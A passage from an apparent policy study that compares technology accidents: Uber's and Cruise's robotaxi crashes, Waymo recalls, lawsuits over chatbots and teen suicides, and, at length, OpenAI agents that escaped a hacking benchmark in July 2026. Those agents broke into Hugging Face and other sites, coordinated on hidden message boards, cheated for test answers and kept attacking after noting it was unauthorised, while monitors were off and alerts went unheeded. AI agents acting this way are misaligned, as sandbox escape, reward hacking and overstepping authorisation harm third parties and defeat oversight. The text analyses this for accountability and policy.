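The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never predicted her path correctly. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, it left emergency braking to the operator, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into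 the car. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

In the first official explanation, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid, and police released a video in which the road looks almost black. Polk (2019), a county prosecutor who reviewed the case, wrote that the video probably did not depict the events accurately, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or slow down.

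The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs. Ranking Vasquez's failure above Uber's is debatable, because Uber had recently cut its crews from two people to one and left the remaining person with a monitoring job that people do badly. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assumed that pilots would correct MCAS within four seconds.

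The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, but prosecutors blamed the operator alone. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Polk in a neighbouring county. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and did not explain why. Maricopa's prosecutors then took the case back and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Edmond Awad's experiments had found that people also tend to blame the person more than the machine when both make a mistake.

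Arizona's government singled out Uber. Governor Doug Ducey had loosened the rules on 1 March 2018 to allow cars with nobody inside. On 26 March he suspended Uber's testing and, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2018), called the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put safety first. The suspension left other companies free to continue under the loosened rules, and Waymo opened a taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs that December. The NTSB wanted Arizona to make every company apply for permission and to have experts judge the applications.

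Uber added safeguards when it resumed testing in December 2018. Each car had two people in it, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking switched back on. Uber also ran a simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. This is limited evidence of improvement, because engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can easily prepare for it. In December 2020 Uber abandoned its own programme. It sold the division to a start-up called Aurora and invested $400 million for a 26 percent stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation*. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year during the pandemic, so the crash was at most one of its reasons.

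### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

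Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before company representatives met officials the next morning. The representatives planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", so none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging properly.

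Cruise's leaders made this mistake partly because they were worried about framing. Early news reports had suggested that the taxi caused the accident, and the executives were determined to correct them. They were right that the other driver had caused the first impact, but they kept telling journalists only that part of the story after they had learned the rest.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent in the oral briefings. Cruise also sent NHTSA a copy of the full video on the same day, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging. However, its written report to the agency and a later report both left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise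 Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, did not receive the video until 19 October, two weeks after asking for it, one of its staff stated in a declaration to the commission.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The fines were small. The utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million and federal prosecutors $500,000. The injured woman received $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Cruise recalled its cars, its chief executive left, and by September 2024 the company was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas.

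In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxis and abandoned the programme. In its statement (GM 2024), the company cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, but did not mention the accident. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

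### Waymo

In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the reduction is clear.

The NTSB and NHTSA nevertheless both opened investigations after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car was travelling at 17 miles an hour, and the girl had run out between stopped cars. She had minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

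In a second, longer-lasting problem, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). A year later NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, and noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but the company had declared a fault repaired when it was not, as British officials did with the Comet in March 1954.

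In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from state freeways. It said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the school bus recall also covered nearly the whole fleet, the fleet had grown by almost half in a year of constant investigation.

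### Did candour make the difference?

All of Cruise's fines were for what it had reported rather than for how its car had driven, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". These facts suggest, but do not prove, that Cruise failed because it misled regulators.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death, 2018 | One serious injury, 2023 | Minor injury to a child, 2026 |
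| Official penalty for withholding facts | No | Yes | None known |
| State's response | Arizona suspended its testing | California suspended its driverless permits | California barred it from freeways |
| Finances of the programme | Owner losing billions a year | Over $10 billion lost | Backed by Alphabet's profits |
| Firm's programme | Reform, then abandonment | Reform, then abandonment | Reform through recalls; still growing |

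The best evidence that candour mattered comes from the California DMV, which regulated both Cruise and Waymo. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the department had Cruise halve its fleet. In November 2026 it kept Waymo off freeways. Both were partial limits imposed in response to bad driving. The department fully suspended Cruise's driverless service only when it also believed that the company had misrepresented safety information.

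That comparison is suggestive, but a Cruise taxi also dragged a woman along a street in October 2023, and nothing as bad had happened in the other two cases. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the vehicles' unsafe performance first and misrepresentation second. San Francisco's officials had also been asking for limits on robotaxis before the crash. If Cruise had described the dragging at once, the DMV might well have suspended the company anyway, though probably for less time.

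Whether the companies were candid also does little to explain why they gave up. Uber was not penalised for concealment, but it gave up too. Cruise had a new safety chief and cars back on the road when GM ended its funding. Both owners were spending heavily on a service that earned little, and Waymo was ahead of them. The accident contributed to GM's decision by keeping Cruise off the streets while Waymo expanded, and withholding facts probably kept it off longer. Otherwise these cases resemble reactors and airships, which people abandoned when the business was weak and a substitute was available.

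### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months in intimate conversations with one of them before he died by suicide in February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders that summer and licensed their technology.

Garcia's lawyers treated the app as a defective product. Under strict product liability, a family must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate, and that this caused the harm, but it does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The theory faces several obstacles, because courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, the US Constitution protects speech, and judges have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible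 for a suicide.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in three other states, so no jury decided those cases. Distillers and Boeing had likewise settled most of the claims against them.

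In the second well-known case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had intervened. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. In Deborah Stone's terms, this changed their causal story from inadvertent to intentional, which could bring punitive damages.

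OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Like a finding of pilot error, this defense blames the user, and it is open to the same objection, since a company that offers its product to teenagers should expect some of them to misuse it. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, several of them over the deaths of adults.

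News reports cannot show how many deaths chatbots have caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would have died even if chatbots did not exist, and a chatbot may have persuaded others to get help. The lawsuits are better evidence about particular conversations because the families have the transcripts.

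Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, abandoning the product for that group. On 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits must have hurt the company, but it had also lost its founders to Google two months before Garcia sued. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Here too, the product is to continue after its maker's bankruptcy, though without the accounts of under-18s, according to the company's announcement.

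### A defective product or a machine out of control

The families' frame is close to what Gamson and Modigliani called public accountability in the nuclear debate. In this frame, a company made a dangerous design choice for profit, children suffered, and the remedy is to redesign the product and make the company pay. Under the runaway frame, the same story would be about a machine that turned on a child. That version is more frightening, but it gives families nobody to sue and legislators little to write into a bill.

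New York legislated first. In May 2025, seven months after Garcia's lawsuit, it required companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The law took effect that November. On 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law that Garcia had campaigned for, SB 243, which adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to banning such chatbots for minors. A few weeks later, Character.AI voluntarily went further than SB 243 required.

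The defective-product frame therefore produced binding law somewhat faster in the United States. The companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, took about nine months to pass, while the effort to regulate the most advanced models took about twenty. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on catastrophic risks from those models in 2024, then signed the country's first law on the subject two weeks before he signed SB 243. Families could also sue under product liability law without waiting for any legislature.

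The framing probably explains only part of why the laws passed so quickly. Children are sympathetic victims, as they were in the campaign for the 1938 drug law, and a reminder every three hours costs a company very little. The laws were easy to pass because they protect people who talk to a chatbot, but this also makes them narrow. They would not have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because no customer was using the models.

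## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and the datasets for training and testing them. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack, from start to finish, to AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer. The company did not know whose agents they were, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

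### A test that got out

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its customer safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the agents that caused the damage ran on a research model the company never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling.

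According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got onto the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of source code, and copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and advised users to replace theirs. Nobody was hurt, and the breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

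METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reconstructed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to the test. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

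The agents gained nothing from the breach. Most of them had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they kept looking for a proper solution because they had read on the internet that the test might check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent that came across the board noted that its users' conduct was "clearly unethical" and left without taking part.

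Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how people understood the breach, but the main facts have independent support. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. In files the agents had stored, OpenAI later found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The outside review by METR and Redwood is weaker support. They worked with OpenAI's cooperation and spent six days on the reconstruction, and Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, call their investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

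### Missed signs and later disclosures

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Agents probing the research network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
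| 4–5 July | Agents had crashed an internal service and taken administrator control of it | Engineers repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on the same service | OpenAI stopped the test and, a day later, connected it to Hugging Face |

The last alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of that alert but gave the company too much credit. In its August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that during these tests it had not run its software that reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The company estimated that doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before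 the breach.

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of which they had only read. It had found no other break-in on the scale of Hugging Face's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reported this as attempts to breach four other companies. Readers of the headline could not tell whether the agents had entered a customer's account or the company hosting it, which is much more serious.

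People outside OpenAI found the next cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that agents had turned the site into another message board and that OpenAI had not disclosed this for weeks. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had identified 12 more websites where agents had taken unauthorised actions. The researchers could say only that OpenAI had seemingly built the agents. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dated the first intrusions at Hugging Face to May, when agents hijacked users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site. OpenAI's August report had described part of this activity as separate, with no known connection to the July breach.

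The most damaging disclosure came on 29 September, when the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees were anonymous, but the reporters had seen the messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of the article. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account that the leaders handling the July alert had not grasped what the agents were doing, but they make it harder to describe the lapse as an oversight.

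### Five frames

For five days, the breach was understood as a crime by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face wondered whether the intruder had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model that had none. After OpenAI came forward, the two companies described the same events differently. In the heading of its first announcement, OpenAI said they would "partner to address" a security incident. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five competing ways of framing the breach followed.

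| Frame | Problem | Cause | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Machines are escaping human control | The models' own conduct | The models, or nobody | A way to shut models down |
| Security failure | A company ran a dangerous test carelessly | Weak isolation, no monitoring, ignored alerts | OpenAI's managers | Outside oversight and liability |
| Hype | A company is advertising its product | Marketing | OpenAI and credulous reporters | Treat it as an ordinary hack |
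| Open models | Defenders lack tools as good as the attackers' | Secrecy, and safeguards that also block defenders | Companies that keep their models closed | Open models and shared findings |
| Warning shot | Agents can now get past existing safeguards | Abilities growing faster than protections | The whole industry | Stronger safeguards, and slower development where needed |

News coverage first described the models as rogue. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although the company's announcement never used it and called the models "hyperfocused". Fortune (2026) objected the next day that OpenAI had removed the guardrails on purpose and told the models to hack something. The objection is largely right. OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers and found that the models'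 tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

The rogue-machine frame has some basis, though, because several agents recorded that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway. This is hard to fit into Deborah Stone's scheme of causal stories, in which the mechanical story blames whoever designed the machine. Calling the machine rogue shifts blame away from its designers, which benefits them.

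People who framed the breach as a security failure linked it back to OpenAI's conduct. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, was worried less about malicious AI than about weak safeguards around a very capable system. Fortune (2026) reported that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, wanted OpenAI's management replaced and compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a car whose maker knew about a dangerous fuel tank. In Stone's terms, the story in July was about inadvertent harm, and the *New York Times* article moved it towards intentional harm. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death changed in the same way when his parents amended it.

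This frame has the strongest evidence of the five, and much of it came from OpenAI. But the breach also raised questions about whether AI companies' test environments and safeguards can keep pace with their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Treating it only as a case of one bad company would therefore be too simple.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, thought OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI seemed to believe any publicity was good publicity. The law professor Kate Klonick also read the episode as self-serving hype. Their criticism of the tone was fair, since OpenAI used the announcement to describe its models as state of the art and to invite security teams to apply for access. But hype doesn't explain the breach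 itself, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the authorities before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticised people who played the breach down. The columnist disclosed being engaged to someone who works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Hugging Face argued for open models, which anyone can download and run. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them. They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that ran on their own machines. This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control, but not that every capable model should be open, and Hugging Face itself wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Delangue went further,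 saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He had believed this for years, and his company's business depends on it. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson, warning that open models would soon match the abilities of the ones that had escaped.

OpenAI adopted the last frame in August, when it called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. By then it had admitted to missed alerts and missing monitors, so the phrase did not take the place of an admission. But it did spread the responsibility, because presenting the breach as a lesson for everyone made OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July seem minor. Some of its staff seem to have been sincerely alarmed. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a round-up of the online argument, describes an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon as apparently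 "spooked".

### What governments did

The first official texts described the breach mildly. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the opportunities and risks of AI agents. The notice described the breach as "testing conducted by OpenAI" in which models had accessed Hugging Face. An official who relied on it would have learned that a test had gone further than expected, but little about OpenAI losing control of the test.

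Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 10 September. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October and requested internal documents. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing, and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. His letter combined the security-failure frame with the fear behind the rogue frame. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported separate queries from other lawmakers and linked them to worry in Washington about AI escaping human control.

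Supporters of the AI Kill Switch bill drafted it before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have inspired it. The bill's name fits the rogue frame, in which the danger is a machine that will not stop. It is doubtful that a switch would have helped, because OpenAI could have halted the test at any time from May onwards. It lacked somebody who understood the alerts and had the authority to act on them. Another bill, which opponents blocked, would have created an AI Safety Board to address a different gap. The NTSB can investigate an air crash without the manufacturer's permission, while METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI agreed to show them.

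California's law on advanced models, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, had a gap too. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the breach qualified. OpenAI announced its part in the breach the day after discovering it, so the deadline would have changed little, though it might have mattered more for the German wiki.

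Criminal law fits the breach no better. Hutchins pointed out that prosecutors must show that a person knowingly hacked a website, and no OpenAI employee had told the agents to enter Hugging Face.

The main federal action was a voluntary White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and on the day of the *New York Times* article. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An internal team with the power to stop a test is close to what OpenAI needed in June.

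Voluntary rules have a mixed record after accidents. Britain replaced the Dunlop committee's voluntary arrangement for new drugs with a licensing law after four years. American nuclear utilities heeded INPO, the industry's own inspectorate, partly because the NRC could close a badly run plant. No American agency has that power over an AI company, so the accord depends more on the companies' goodwill and their fear that Congress might legislate.

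OpenAI made the most concrete changes itself. It locked away the research model behind the breach and paused a late stage of training on models it intended to release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who receive a serious alert must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also delayed Astra, its next major model, but had released it and an updated version by November. OpenAI thus abandoned one research model and reformed its wider programme.

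### Public opinion

The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Most of the shift came before the breach, as most of the shift in opinion on nuclear reactors came before Three Mile Island. Pew's question is also a poor measure of how people reacted to the breach, because a person can worry about jobs, schoolwork or fake videos and have no view about AI agents that leave a test environment.

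Polls from the autumn of 2026 measure reactions to more than the breach. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's admission, Americans also heard about the German wiki and the ignored emails, and probably about the researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction. Solender and Curi attribute the rising concern in Congress largely to those estimates. To isolate much of the breach's own effect, a pollster would need to have asked similar people the same question about loss of control in the spring and again in August. Message tests by advocacy groups, like the framing experiments, usually leave out rival accounts.

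Popular films had already given people a frame for the breach, as *The China Syndrome* had for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Commenters on Hugging Face's disclosure compared the attack to the *Terminator* films, and one called it "literally the plot of terminator 2".

### Earlier forecasts

Before the breach, CNAS, a Washington think tank, feared that one disaster could stunt AI as Three Mile Island had supposedly stunted nuclear power. The breach has not had that effect. OpenAI resumed releasing models within months, and its competitors had little reason to stop. But CNAS was writing about a catastrophe, so a breach that injured nobody is a weak test of its forecast.

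*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* advised people who want to influence policy to prepare their frames before the event. That advice looks sound, as Delangue had an argument for open models ready, Marcus had been criticising the company for years, and the Kill Switch bill was already written. But everyone else had prepared too, and no single account had become dominant by December.

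In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to worry at once. He cited an experiment in which people alone in a room filling with smoke usually reported it, while people in groups usually watched each other and stayed put. His essay was about how close advanced AI was, not about accidents, but the response to the breach partly fits the pattern he described, since some commentators dismissed it as marketing. Contrary to his argument, however, the company responsible raised the alarm itself, and senators of both parties wrote letters.

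*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came closest in outline. In its October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo about an untrustworthy model to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee the work jointly. The actual article appeared a year earlier, and the accord is looser. The fictional model was also scheming against its makers, while OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test. That difference matters for policy because better isolation and monitoring should work well against cheating but may not work against scheming.

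The outcome so far also fits the Option Space's conditions for an international agreement. The cause was clear and the harm crossed borders, but governments had no institution they trusted to handle it, and no binding treaty has followed.

### The breach and the eight factors

The factors that helped to separate reform from abandonment in the earlier accidents mostly point towards reform.

| Factor | The Hugging Face breach |
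|---|---|
| Deaths | None |
| Cause that engineers could fix | Partly: isolation and monitoring, yes; the models' readiness to cheat, not yet |
| Good substitute | None for AI in general, several for OpenAI's models |
| Organised opponents | Some, with no agreed demand |
| Economic health beforehand | Strong demand, heavy spending |
| Trusted investigator | Partly: outside reviewers working with the company's cooperation |
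| Bill already drafted | Yes |
| "Could not happen here" | Hard to argue if other models soon match OpenAI's, as the company expects |

The earlier cases differed most on the two economic factors, and on both AI looks more like jet airliners than like American reactors in 1979. Demand for AI is growing, and a business that gave it up would have no comparable substitute. OpenAI is more vulnerable than AI as a whole because its customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon, which airlines with 737 MAXs on order could not do.

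The entry for opponents is the least certain. Campaigners against advanced AI have organised since about 2023, but they are far less settled than the German anti-nuclear movement was in 2011, and they disagree about whether to ask for a pause, a regulator or a ban. Another breach could change that. Officials grounded the Comet and the MAX only after another crash, and OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon.

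The response to the breach so far fits poorly with Kingdon's theory that a crisis produces law quickly when a proposal is waiting. Congress passed Kefauver's drug bill less than three months after Mintz's story about Frances Kelsey. The AI Kill Switch bill had still not become law in early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement. Kefauver had three years of hearings behind him and a president who wanted to sign the bill, and his opponents had to justify their position to parents.
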